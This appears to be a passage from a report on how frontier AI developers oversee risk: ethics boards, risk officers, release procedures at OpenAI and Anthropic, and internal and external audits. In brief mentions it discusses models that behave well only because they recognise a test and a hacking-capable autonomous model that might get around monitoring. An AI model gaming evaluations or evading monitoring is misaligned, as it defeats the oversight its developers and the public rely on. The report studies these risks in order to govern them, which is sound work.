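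Meta was probably willing to be bound by the Oversight Board's decisions because the board's responsibilities are narrow. Meta loses very little if the board restores a post that Meta wanted to remove, whereas a board that blocks a new AI model could cost the model's developer billions of dollars. The Oversight Board shows that a company can bind itself to an outside body's decisions, but it is weak evidence that any company would do so for model releases.

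Its procedures would also need to change. In-person meetings require eight weeks' notice and remote meetings require two days', except in an imminent emergency. When Larkfield's tests on Wednesday cast doubt on a release planned for Friday, a board with these rules would have to invoke the emergency exception.

### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI created a council in October 2025 to advise on how its products affect users' mental health. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* reported eight members at launch, from fields such as psychology and psychiatry. By June 2026, OpenAI's announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), listed only six and did not explain the change. In the announcement, OpenAI says it remains responsible for its own decisions.

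The council is close to a panel of advisers. For example, OpenAI consulted individual members about which parental controls to build first and how to notify parents whose child seems to be in distress. It also worked with the council on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

Within hours of the council's launch, Sam Altman announced a plan to let adults use ChatGPT for erotica. The members later warned unanimously that it could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would almost certainly get access, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI kept working on the feature. In March 2026 it postponed the launch indefinitely but said it still intended to go ahead. The company cited other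 priorities, internal concerns and technical challenges, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

The council may have contributed to the delay, but outsiders can't tell because they know of its advice only through the press. The evidence so far is that the council influences how OpenAI builds a feature, but it is much less clear whether the council can influence the decision to launch one.

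### Could an ethics board be the Code's independent body?

Schuett and colleagues see ethics boards as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates the work of other bodies. The Code goes further by letting a suitable independent body replace the directors' committee. A weak ethics board does little harm alongside a good committee but could do a lot if it replaced one.

The Code's "suitable independent body" is better read as one that is independent of the executives whose work it oversees, even if the company funds it, because the body is an alternative to the supervising directors, whom the company also pays. A committee of employees who report to those executives would still fail this test. A stricter reading would apply the Code's definition of "independent external", which, in the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, rules out financial dependence on the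 company. Even a board with Meta's structure would probably fail under that definition, because its money ultimately comes from the company.

"Suitable" presumably means able to supervise the company's risk processes. OpenAI's well-being council, for example, would not qualify because it advises on a different subject. The body's decisions do not have to be binding, but a company that assigns oversight to a council must give it the resources that Measure 8.2 requires.

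Larkfield could try to meet the condition with a council of eight professors who meet every quarter but have no access to unreleased models. The professors could do the job without that access if they received the test results and the draft Model Report before each release and could question the testers. Oversight concerns processes, and directors don't usually test models themselves either.

Council members who learn nothing about a model until it is public can only review past decisions. They might discover that Larkfield skipped tests before its last three releases, which would be useful, but they couldn't raise a concern before the next one. The Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and a council that never sees this process in time to question it is hardly overseeing it. Axon's board members saw products long before the public did, which is a good answer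 if Larkfield objects that outsiders could leak its secrets.

An external board with a veto over releases but no technical staff has more power than the Code requires, but it can't tell a thorough test from a superficial one. It can still use its veto sensibly on some questions, for example by blocking a release until the chief risk officer has given a written opinion. But it may also approve whatever the company presents confidently, or block models because they sound frightening.

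Larkfield could fix this by giving the board money to hire a few engineers and pay outside testers, and by having the internal auditors send it reports. Until then, the board would probably be independent enough but not suitable, and Larkfield would have difficulty showing that it had met Measure 8.2.

Axon's original board comes closest to what the Code seems to require, though Axon is not known as a developer of general-purpose AI models. The board was mostly independent of the executives, saw plans early and had staff support. Axon could bypass it, but the Code would help to address that weakness because a signatory must implement the processes its Framework describes. If Larkfield's Framework required it to consult an ethics board before every release, releasing a model without doing so would breach the Code, and the AI Office could pursue the breach. Larkfield could remove the requirement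 from its Framework, but it would have to record and explain the change.

### The charge of public relations

Critics often call ethics boards "ethics washing", meaning that companies use them to look responsible without changing what they do. Common Dreams (2019) reported that Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher, used the term about Google's council. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019), Google hoped the council would help it avoid scandals, staff protests and legal trouble. Max Isaacs, a lawyer who worked with Axon's board, objects to relying on companies to set up such boards at all.

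Bryson's account is the best defence of Google. The people she spoke to there seemed deeply worried about face recognition, had a real policy for the council to criticise and wanted members who would say exactly what they thought. She argues that companies must comply with laws when they come but can't simply wait for them. Her account is credible evidence that some people at Google were sincere, but it doesn't show that the company would have changed the policy, and the council closed before anyone could find out.

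A company's motives for creating an ethics board may matter less than critics suggest. If Axon wanted its board partly for its reputation, the members had some leverage, because they could damage that reputation by resigning. Axon's pause on the day of the resignations suggests that this leverage was real. The threat of resignation works only when members are well known and free to speak, and when the public knows what they advised.

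After Google closed its AI ethics council, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper proposed a board that would meet more often and publish specific recommendations. The company would then say publicly whether it had followed them and why (quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee*, 2019). Outsiders could then count how often the board had changed a decision. A developer may have to keep some details of dangerous capabilities secret, but it could publish the rest and send the full record to the AI Office.

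By this test, the charge is unfair to Axon's first board, which changed several products and published reports. The charge is much more plausible against Axon's second council, which had no public record in 2023. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from the first board, still thinks that ethics needs the backing of law, because a company can ignore ethical advice when it conflicts with profit.

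## Risk officers and internal safety committees

A company's own risk staff can watch its models every day, whereas an outside council may meet four times a year. The Code calls the staff's role support and monitoring, and gives companies the option of assigning it to an executive with no research or product duties. That executive's staff run risk assessments or check those done by others, question the heads of research and product about the results, advise on releases and take unresolved concerns to the directors. Schuett adds less visible work, such as drafting policies, training researchers to follow them and counting incidents.

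### Advice, challenge and veto

Chief risk officers can have very different amounts of power. Suppose Larkfield's chief risk officer suspects that a new model could help amateurs make a biological weapon.

- With a right to advise, she can tell the chief executive not to release the model. He only has to listen.
- With a right to challenge, she can ask the head of research how his staff tested the model, and he has to produce evidence or test again.
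- With a veto, she can stop the release until she changes her mind or someone above her overrules her.

Support and monitoring under the Code covers advice and challenge but not a veto. Challenge is useful because a weak test makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic (2026) describes a 2024 review which found that some of the company's evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that this had hidden much. Still, an officer who saw only the scores could not have noticed the omissions. If she had a veto but no right to question the testers, she might have confidently approved the model.

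A risk officer who can't veto a release can still take her concerns to the directors, who can stop it. This option makes her advice harder to ignore, but going to the directors takes time, and if she does it often, the chief executive will probably stop confiding in her.

### A release decision at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that may give people with basic scientific training real help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes this as a "High" capability, which requires adequate safeguards before release. (The next level, "Critical", requires them even during development.) The decision then goes through these steps:

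1. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report. It can conclude that the model has reached the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials by outside evaluators.
3. Staff write a Safeguards Report on how someone could cause the harm, what would prevent it, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains.
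4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence on the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes others.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The group can challenge the evidence, but it only advises on the release itself. Under the framework, leadership can decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". This worry is reasonable, since a committee that never finished its review would in effect have a veto. But a deadline would solve that problem just as well, without letting leadership skip the group. For example, leadership could be allowed to go ahead without the group's answer only after five days.

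The group also depends on the leadership it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Leadership can drop a member who objects too often by not reappointing them. The framework does not name the members, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out in 2025, so outsiders can't check how many of them run research or products.

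The group has some power of its own earlier in the process. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and set the thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. It also decides whether a doubtful case falls under the framework. OpenAI records the group's reasoning and lets employees request a summary of its recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. A chief executive who overrode the group would therefore have to expect the staff to find out, and they can exert strong pressure, as they did in November 2023.

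In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company had slowed its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities but had not disclosed who made that decision. This is decent evidence that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a model, but no evidence either way about the Safety Advisory Group. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also preparing another version of the framework that month, so parts of the procedure may have changed.

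OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires. It is separate from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as still the foundation of its approach. The summary identifies OpenAI Ireland as the provider in the EU and assigns oversight there to that subsidiary's board rather than to OpenAI's better-known safety committee.

The summary does not name a monitoring executive. It instead refers readers to the part of the Preparedness Framework that describes the Safety Advisory Group. The unredacted version that goes to the AI Office may well name someone. The more practical gap is that the summary mentions no way for a warning about a particular model to reach the Irish directors, though they do receive material updates to the document.

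### The same decision at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, than on a committee. The officer is the staff member responsible for implementing the policy, and the post has existed since the first version in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, reviews major contracts against it, oversees its resources, receives reports of violations and approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models.

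Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Its experts write the draft, and other staff look for gaps and weak methods. The report and their criticisms then go to the chief executive and the officer, who decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what this means for deployment. They must then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a strength because the directors and trustees see the objections that the decision-makers rejected. OpenAI's safety committee can demand reports, but the company's framework does not entitle the committee to see dissenting views.

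If the biological model were ready between two Risk Reports, the officer would approve its release on the basis of the company's risk assessments. Anthropic would also have to publish an analysis of the model if it were significantly more capable than models whose risks the company had already analysed publicly. However, the policy sets out steps for internal criticism and joint approval only for the Risk Reports, so a launch between reports may depend heavily on the officer's own judgement.

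The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. Since both have to approve the Risk Report, the natural reading is that either can refuse. That would give the officer something close to a veto, and considerably more power than the Safety Advisory Group has. But the policy also does not specify who appoints and removes the officer. If the chief executive can do both alone, he could get around the veto by replacing an officer who refuses to approve the report.

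#### What changed in 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, tied the decision to fixed conditions. Either the model was far enough from the capability thresholds, or it had passed one and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, dropped this structure and the earlier pledge to pause. Anthropic now has to explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks.

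The new policy makes the officer's job harder. Under the old one, an officer who refused a release could point to a missing safeguard. Now the officer has to argue that the chief executive has weighed the risks and benefits wrongly, which is a much more personal disagreement. The officer's independence therefore matters more, but the new policy adds no protection for it.

The 2026 policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report if a marginal risk analysis plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. In such an analysis, the company argues that its model adds little to the danger because competitors' models already create most of it. Requiring approval seems wise, since the argument is tempting when companies are racing and every competitor can use it. But the chief executive and the officer will presumably decide whether the argument played a major part, and if they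 decide it didn't, they can act without that approval.

OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Its framework requires the company to publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, but doesn't require special approval by the board.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. The reports, reviews and briefings give the trustees much more to examine than their right to elect directors does. However, the board need only consult the trust before changing the policy that grants these rights.

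### G42 and Microsoft

Few other developers describe such a post. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published policies of twelve companies and found that only Anthropic's described an executive risk officer in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a related role without properly describing it. The comparison covers what companies had written down by 2025, which may differ from what they do.

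G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi that had not signed the Code by September 2026, has a Frontier AI Governance Board, which is a management body rather than a board of directors. If the heads of research and product hold a majority of the votes on such a body, it is mostly a way for risk owners to make decisions together. It comes much closer to the Code's idea of monitoring if lawyers and risk staff run it and the risk owners only answer questions.

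At Microsoft, executives or their delegates decide on the riskiest models. This makes it clear who is responsible, whereas members of a committee can shift blame to one another. But it doesn't show who advises the executive, who could have a strong independent team or rely entirely on the people who built the model. A company of Microsoft's size has to delegate, and the delegate could be a manager whose own product is due to use the model. To qualify for the Code's presumption, Microsoft would have to identify a second executive who has no such product.

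### Is an approving officer monitoring risk or owning it?

According to Schuett, a legal team that only supports others, for instance by writing opinions, belongs to the second line, which monitors. If the team is responsible for compliance, it belongs to the first line, which owns the risk. By this standard, Anthropic's officer is partly in the first line, because the officer and the chief executive make the final decision.

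To meet the Code's condition, an officer must have no research or product duties. Approving a model is not the same as building or selling it, so the officer could approve releases and still meet the condition. Anthropic's policy requires only "a designated member of staff" and does not itself rule out research or product duties. A head of research could therefore hold the post under the policy, but would not qualify under the Code's presumption.

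Even an officer who meets the Code's test has a problem after the release, because they must review their own decision to approve the model. Suppose the officer approves the biological model in March, and in April users find a way around its safeguards. The officer who should now call for its withdrawal found those safeguards adequate a month earlier. Bank supervisors had much the same worry about risk officers who chair loan committees.

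To address this, Anthropic lets staff report violations to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and requires that complaints about the officer can reach a board member. These measures help with misconduct, but less with an honest mistake that the officer is slow to admit. It would probably be better to give the officer the power to block releases but no duty to approve them, and to have someone else reassess each model once it is in use. Otherwise the officer is a valuable second decision-maker, but the company still needs a monitor.

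### Research and safety under one executive

OpenAI is a current test case for the rule on separate duties. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) described the change as a merger of safety and research under a new vice-president.

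An executive who leads both research and safety can move good researchers to safety work without negotiating with another department, and can build safeguards into a model from the start. But that executive can't fill the Code's monitoring role, because they would be monitoring research they lead.

In August OpenAI named Saachi Jain its head of safety. If she also runs research, the same objection applies to her. If she runs only safety but reports to the executive who runs both, she is in the same position as Larkfield's head of safety. The wording of the Code allows this arrangement, but her boss can overrule her.

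It is less clear whether someone who leads only safety research counts as independent of research. A lot of safety research creates no systemic risk of its own, so a literal ban on "research" would exclude some of the best-qualified people for little benefit. Whether the lead would be evaluating her own work matters more. Someone who measures what models can do could plausibly serve as a monitor, but someone who spent a year building a filter against dangerous biology questions should not be the one to decide whether it works.

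Some work both measures a model's capabilities and helps to develop them. For example, a good test of whether a model can do AI research also shows the research team what to improve. OpenAI's spokesperson told The Next Web that "strong research leaders" cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. These leaders could count as monitors if they only measure these capabilities and don't help to develop them, but we can't tell from the title alone.

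### Expertise against distance

The case against separate risk staff is that they know too little, or that their work becomes a formality. This argument arose in 2026 over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team but did not dispute the division by subject, replying that the leads for each subject all report to Jain.

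The Next Web sets out the case for placing safety specialists with engineering teams instead of in a central team. A central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, and its members don't work as closely with the models as the engineers do. Specialists who sit with the engineers will hear about odd results the day they appear.

The critics of bank risk departments whom Schuett cites complained that risk staff lacked expertise, and also that they were too close to the people making the profits and adopted their attitude to risk. Moving specialists into the research teams helps with expertise but makes this closeness worse.

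A second reporting line is the usual compromise. Larkfield could place a virologist in the team that trains its models but have her report to the chief risk officer. She would send test results to the head of research and the risk officer at the same time. If she and the head of research disagreed about a result, the risk officer would decide what went into the risk assessment.

Whether this arrangement works depends mainly on which manager controls the specialist's career. If the head of research sets her pay and decides on her promotion, her reporting line to the risk officer will have little effect. Even with the right manager, she may come to think like the colleagues she works beside after two years, so Larkfield should rotate its specialists between teams. Reporting to two managers also takes time and causes arguments. That is a fair objection for a routine update, but a weaker one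 for a model that might help someone make a weapon.

Embedding specialists in teams doesn't stop their advice from becoming a formality either, since others are even less likely to notice when a manager ignores a specialist on the team than when a manager ignores a separate department. It would help more to require anyone who rejects a specialist's warning to answer it in writing before the release.

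Larkfield would still need somebody at the centre, because some risks appear only when two subjects are combined. OpenAI's framework gives the example of a model that is very good at hacking and can also work for long periods without human direction. Such a model might get around the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to track every other risk. A cybersecurity specialist and an autonomy specialist could each find their own results tolerable and miss the combined risk. At OpenAI, Jain could put the results together, provided that the leads actually answer to her and not to the teams they sit with.

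The chief risk officer also needs a second reporting line. Schuett recommends that the officer report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Without the line to the committee, Larkfield's chief executive could still suppress the virologist's finding, even though the head of research could not.

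## Internal audit and other assurance

If Larkfield's chief risk officer reports to the directors, they learn how serious she thinks the risks are, but not whether her tests were sound. Under the Code, the role of assurance is to give the directors evidence about the quality of those tests.

An audit is the usual way to provide assurance. The auditor compares what the company does with criteria fixed in advance. Three other activities are easy to confuse with assurance:

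- A model evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can write working attack code. Assurance covers whether the company ran the right evaluations, ran them properly and acted on the results.
- Monitoring is the risk officer's job. Auditors examine whether her monitoring works, so they can't also be the ones who do it.
- Certification confirms that a company meets a published standard, usually in one area. Anthropic holds a certificate for ISO 27001, an information security standard, as Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out. The certificate is no evidence on how well Anthropic tests its models for dangerous knowledge of biology.

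A developer can have many evaluations and certificates and still have little assurance about its governance as a whole or its compliance with its own safety framework. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that any existing checks covered either.

### How an internal audit runs

An internal audit function is a team inside the company that reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. Gomez and colleagues describe how such a team would work at an AI developer, following the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors:

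1. The auditors study the company's strategy and Framework, list its main risks and rate each by likelihood and impact.
2. For each serious risk, they trace how the harm could happen and mark the points where a control should prevent it. For a cyberattack that uses the company's model, these include capability tests before release, filters on the model's output, monitoring for misuse and incident response.
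3. The head of internal audit proposes a plan for roughly the next year, which concentrates on the areas where most risk remains despite the controls. The board approves the plan.
4. In each audit, the team examines whether a control would work if everybody followed it, and then whether it works in practice. A rule that two people must approve every release may be well designed and routinely ignored.
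5. The team writes up each problem as a finding, with a rating, the likely effect, a recommendation, management's response, an owner and a deadline. Management and the board receive the report.
6. Later, the auditors return for evidence that the owner has fixed the problem.

One of their hypothetical findings is that a company deletes its incident logs on the normal schedule, before investigators can use them. The auditors recommend keeping flagged conversations longer, for example for 90 days. The problem is mundane, but it could prevent the company from ever learning why an incident happened, and someone testing the model would be unlikely to notice it.

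Auditors with sufficient evidence can give "reasonable" assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence. If the company restricts their access, they can give only "limited" assurance and should explain why.

The sample plan allows 100 working days for an audit of cyber capability tests and 80 for an audit of incident response. Larkfield's five auditors together have about 1,100 working days a year, enough for perhaps ten such audits. With so few audits, an executive who could remove one from the plan could protect a weak department for years. This is a good reason for the board to approve the plan.

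### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett bases much of his argument on what directors don't know. The chief risk officer reports on the level of risk, and the head of internal audit tells the directors how far they can trust that report.

Internal auditors could examine how a company evaluates its models. The company may not test for some dangerous capabilities, its laboratory results may not carry over to real use, and the people who interpret the results may have built the model. A model might also behave well only because it recognises a test. Auditors could compare the company's tests with those of its competitors, and could attend the meetings where staff discuss the results to challenge convenient interpretations. They could also be a trusted contact for employees who discover misconduct, since they are independent of management but can keep sensitive information inside the company.

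Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, and one found that internal audits of IT can improve information security. These findings are encouraging, but none of the studies concerns an AI developer. The findings also have the same weakness as the early research on bank risk officers, because a well-run company may have both good auditors and little fraud without one causing the other.

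Schuett concedes three limits. First, audits create friction. He thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in OpenAI's risk assessment of GPT-4 and delayed its release by weeks or months. But he argues that rushing can cost a company more, as when Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example is not very convincing, since an audit of risk management might well have missed a factual error in a demonstration. Second, senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors. Third, the benefits depend on having people who understand both auditing and AI, and there are few of them.

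These limits weaken his argument about the directors the least. It requires auditors only to find out things that the executives have not told the board, not to know more about AI than the researchers do.

### What to audit, who does it, how often and with what access

Gomez and colleagues set out four choices for a developer that wants an internal audit function. The first is whether to audit the models, the systems around them or the company's governance.

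| Level | Example of what auditors check | Cost | Friction | How fast assurance goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect the model's real behaviour | High | High | Fast |
| System | Whether access controls, logs and incident response work | Medium | Medium | Moderately fast |
| Governance | Whether the right people decide on releases, with the right information | Low | Low | Slowly |
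| All three | Whether decisions, systems and models fit together | High | Medium | Slowly |

Assurance about models becomes outdated quickly because attackers keep finding new ways around their safeguards, while assurance about governance lasts longer because companies seldom change who can approve a release. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the one for governance may be optimistic, since OpenAI reorganised its safety leadership and its Preparedness team within a few weeks in the summer of 2026.

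Governance audits are cheap, but a company that relies on them alone can badly misjudge its risks. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies that a governance audit could have found in good order. It had also failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers then exploited.

Employees, an outside firm or both can carry out internal audits. Employees know the company and keep its secrets inside, but outsiders may suspect that they are not independent. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it needs access to many of those secrets and may also want to sell the company consulting. Gomez and colleagues favour a shared arrangement, in which an internal head of audit runs the function and brings in specialists, though this takes more coordination. A company can also change its arrangement later. The British bank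 Monzo moved from a fully outsourced function in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024.

Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI releases at roughly 110 days, so about three new models could appear between one yearly audit and the next. But auditing everything each quarter would exhaust the staff who answer the auditors' questions. A developer could instead audit governance yearly, audit the fastest-changing areas more often, and conduct rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. It could also run some automated checks continuously, such as those on access logs, although someone would need to audit those checks too.

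For access, Gomez and colleagues use four categories from Homewood and colleagues:

- Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how the company intends to govern itself.
- Procedural information shows how staff are supposed to carry out its policies.
- Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows what they actually do.
- Technical information includes test results, system logs and the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

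The later categories are generally more revealing and more dangerous to leak. Auditors who see only the first two can confirm that a procedure looks sensible, but not that anyone follows it. For example, Boeing had documented procedures for its 737 MAX aircraft, but only audits of the actual work showed that staff systematically failed to follow them.

### Did Larkfield follow its own release procedure?

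Suppose the board's risk committee wants to know whether Larkfield followed its release procedure for its last five models. The auditors first have to turn the procedure into statements that can be true or false. Some wording can't be tested this way. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a company that "may also solicit external expert input", which is satisfied whether or not the company consults anyone. Larkfield's auditors note such phrases as a weakness, leave them out of the audit and settle on six checks.

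With only five releases, the auditors examine all of them. They use the server logs to list every version that anyone outside the company could use, instead of relying on the head of product's list of models, and find a sixth, a preview that Larkfield gave to one business partner. The procedure does not specify whether previews count as releases, so they record this gap as a separate finding.

For each of the five models, the auditors read the version of the procedure in force at the time, collect the dated records, and interview a tester and a release engineer without their managers present. They also choose two tests per model at random and have an outside specialist repeat them.

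| Check | Evidence | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ran every required test | Test plan, dated results | 5 of 5 |
| The released version was the tested version | Digital fingerprints of the model files and safeguard settings | 3 of 5 |
| The risk officer gave a written opinion before approval | Signed opinion, approval email | 4 of 5 |
| The chief executive approved the Model Report before release | Signed approval, release log | 5 of 5 |
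| The AI Office had the Model Report by the release date | Submission receipt | 5 of 5 |
| Monitoring for misuse ran from the first day | System logs | 5 of 5 |

Larkfield passed 27 of 30 checks (90%), but it released two of the five models in versions that nobody had fully tested. One was the model that was unexpectedly good at finding software flaws. Its second round of tests began before its safeguards were complete. For the other, engineers loosened a filter three days after the final test because it was blocking harmless questions.

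The auditors conclude that both cases occurred because the procedure has no step that freezes a model after its final test. They rate the finding as high and recommend that the release system block any version whose fingerprint differs from the tested version's.

The head of research and the risk officer see a draft and can correct factual errors, but they can't change the rating. The head of internal audit then sends the report to the chief executive and the risk committee at the same time. The report can't go through the risk officer, because the late opinion was her lapse. The committee meets only once a quarter, so the head of audit also calls its chair immediately in case another release is near.

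The head of research accepts the recommendation and promises to make the change within six weeks. If he refused, the committee would have to decide whether to accept the risk, and its minutes would record the decision. The auditors close the finding only after checking the next two releases.

The audit shows only whether Larkfield followed its procedure, so a company with a weak procedure could pass all 30 checks.

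### The Framework assessment

The Code addresses this limit in Measure 1.3, which requires a yearly assessment of whether a Framework is adequate and whether the signatory has adhered to it. The first year starts when the signatory places the model on the market, but the assessment is due sooner if there are reasonable grounds to believe that adequacy or adherence has been or will be materially undermined. Samwald and colleagues give examples, including major changes in how the company develops models, safeguards that become less effective, and serious incidents or near misses. An incident involving another company's similar model can also oblige Larkfield to reassess its Framework.

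The signatory assesses adequacy by considering whether its processes suit the risks from its models, both now and given how it expects to develop and release them over the next 12 months. It assesses adherence by listing its lapses since the last assessment and identifying what it must do to comply in future. If there is a risk of further lapses, it also needs a plan to fix the problem. Larkfield would have to list the two untested versions if its release procedure is part of its Framework.

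The measure requires signatories to conduct the assessment but not to use an independent assessor. However, the assessment must be "appropriate", and the AI Office could reasonably doubt that one conducted by the head of research alone meets that standard.

Larkfield's risk officer knows the Framework best, but she helped write it and her staff carry out much of it. Internal audit is better placed to assess adherence, which is mostly a question of what people did. Adequacy is harder to assign because assessing it requires forecasting what models will be able to do in a year, which few auditors can do. The risk officer could draft the adequacy assessment and an outside specialist could criticise it, with both documents going to the risk committee.

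Dividing the work this way could hide a connection between the two parts. If staff keep skipping a step, the step may be unworkable, which would make the lapses evidence that the Framework is inadequate. The head of internal audit should therefore read the risk officer's draft before the committee does.

Homewood and colleagues make the same distinction between compliance reviews and adequacy reviews. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to having outsiders review their compliance.

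### Auditors from outside

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for outside audits. Independent auditors would have secure access to confidential information so that they could verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their practices against relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can be misleading about the rest. For example, a developer's main product may be well protected while a preview for a partner has weaker safeguards, as at Larkfield.

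Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and access | Can detect | Can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
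| 2: moderate | Months; deeper access to models, decision records and staff | Sloppy practice; selective use of favourable test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years; all models, decisions and relevant staff | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
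| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommended the first level as a minimum for developers of frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered the first level already achievable, and counted the evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the earliest examples. They expected the second level to be ready by mid-2026, and the third and fourth in 2027 at the earliest, if companies and funders invested heavily.

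A first-level auditor could not have answered the risk committee's question about Larkfield's releases, because a first-level audit focuses on one system and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. Checking that staff followed the release procedure is second-level work. A developer that buys a first-level audit therefore still needs internal auditors, who can also stay all year and follow up on their findings.

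Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to be credible on its own. The Code allows more reliance on it and requires external assurance only "as appropriate". This difference makes sense given who relies on the work. Directors mainly need accurate information, which a good internal team can provide, but the public has less reason to believe even a good one. Outside auditors can also compare several developers and pass on good practice, but they lack agreed, detailed criteria for judging a developer's safety. Until these exist, auditors will often measure a company against its own commitments.

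External audits may soon become normal. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI also supports a proposed American law to that effect.

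These are American developments, but they could make outside audits part of the best practice against which the AI Office judges signatories. If the new auditors only test models, however, the companies' risk processes will remain unaudited.

### Objections to relying on auditors

Most auditors have never trained an AI model. Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm that could review a developer's compliance, and rated the four largest accounting firms high on experience of such reviews but low on AI expertise. Specialist evaluators such as METR were rated the other way round. A developer could hire one of each, although using two firms can make it less clear who is accountable for the result. Lack of AI expertise also matters less in some audits than in others. At Larkfield, most of the checks required only dates, signatures and file fingerprints. Judging whether the tests were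 good enough does require that expertise, and an auditor who can't get a specialist to help should offer only limited assurance.

A more serious worry is that auditors will side with management. According to Brundage and colleagues, the collapses of the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard showed what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. In other fields, independence rules treat a client as a concern once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House agreement and charged them equally would get about 17% of its fees from each.

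The usual safeguards for auditor independence include a ban on auditors selling consulting to companies they audit and a waiting period before they can join one of those companies. It helps if a committee of directors, not the chief executive, hires and dismisses both the outside firm and the head of internal audit. Conflicts of interest in financial auditing have persisted despite major reforms. Brundage and colleagues would prefer payment arrangements that don't make auditors financially dependent on their clients, and wanted progress on these by the end of 2026. As long as developers pay their auditors directly, some scepticism about favourable reports is justified.

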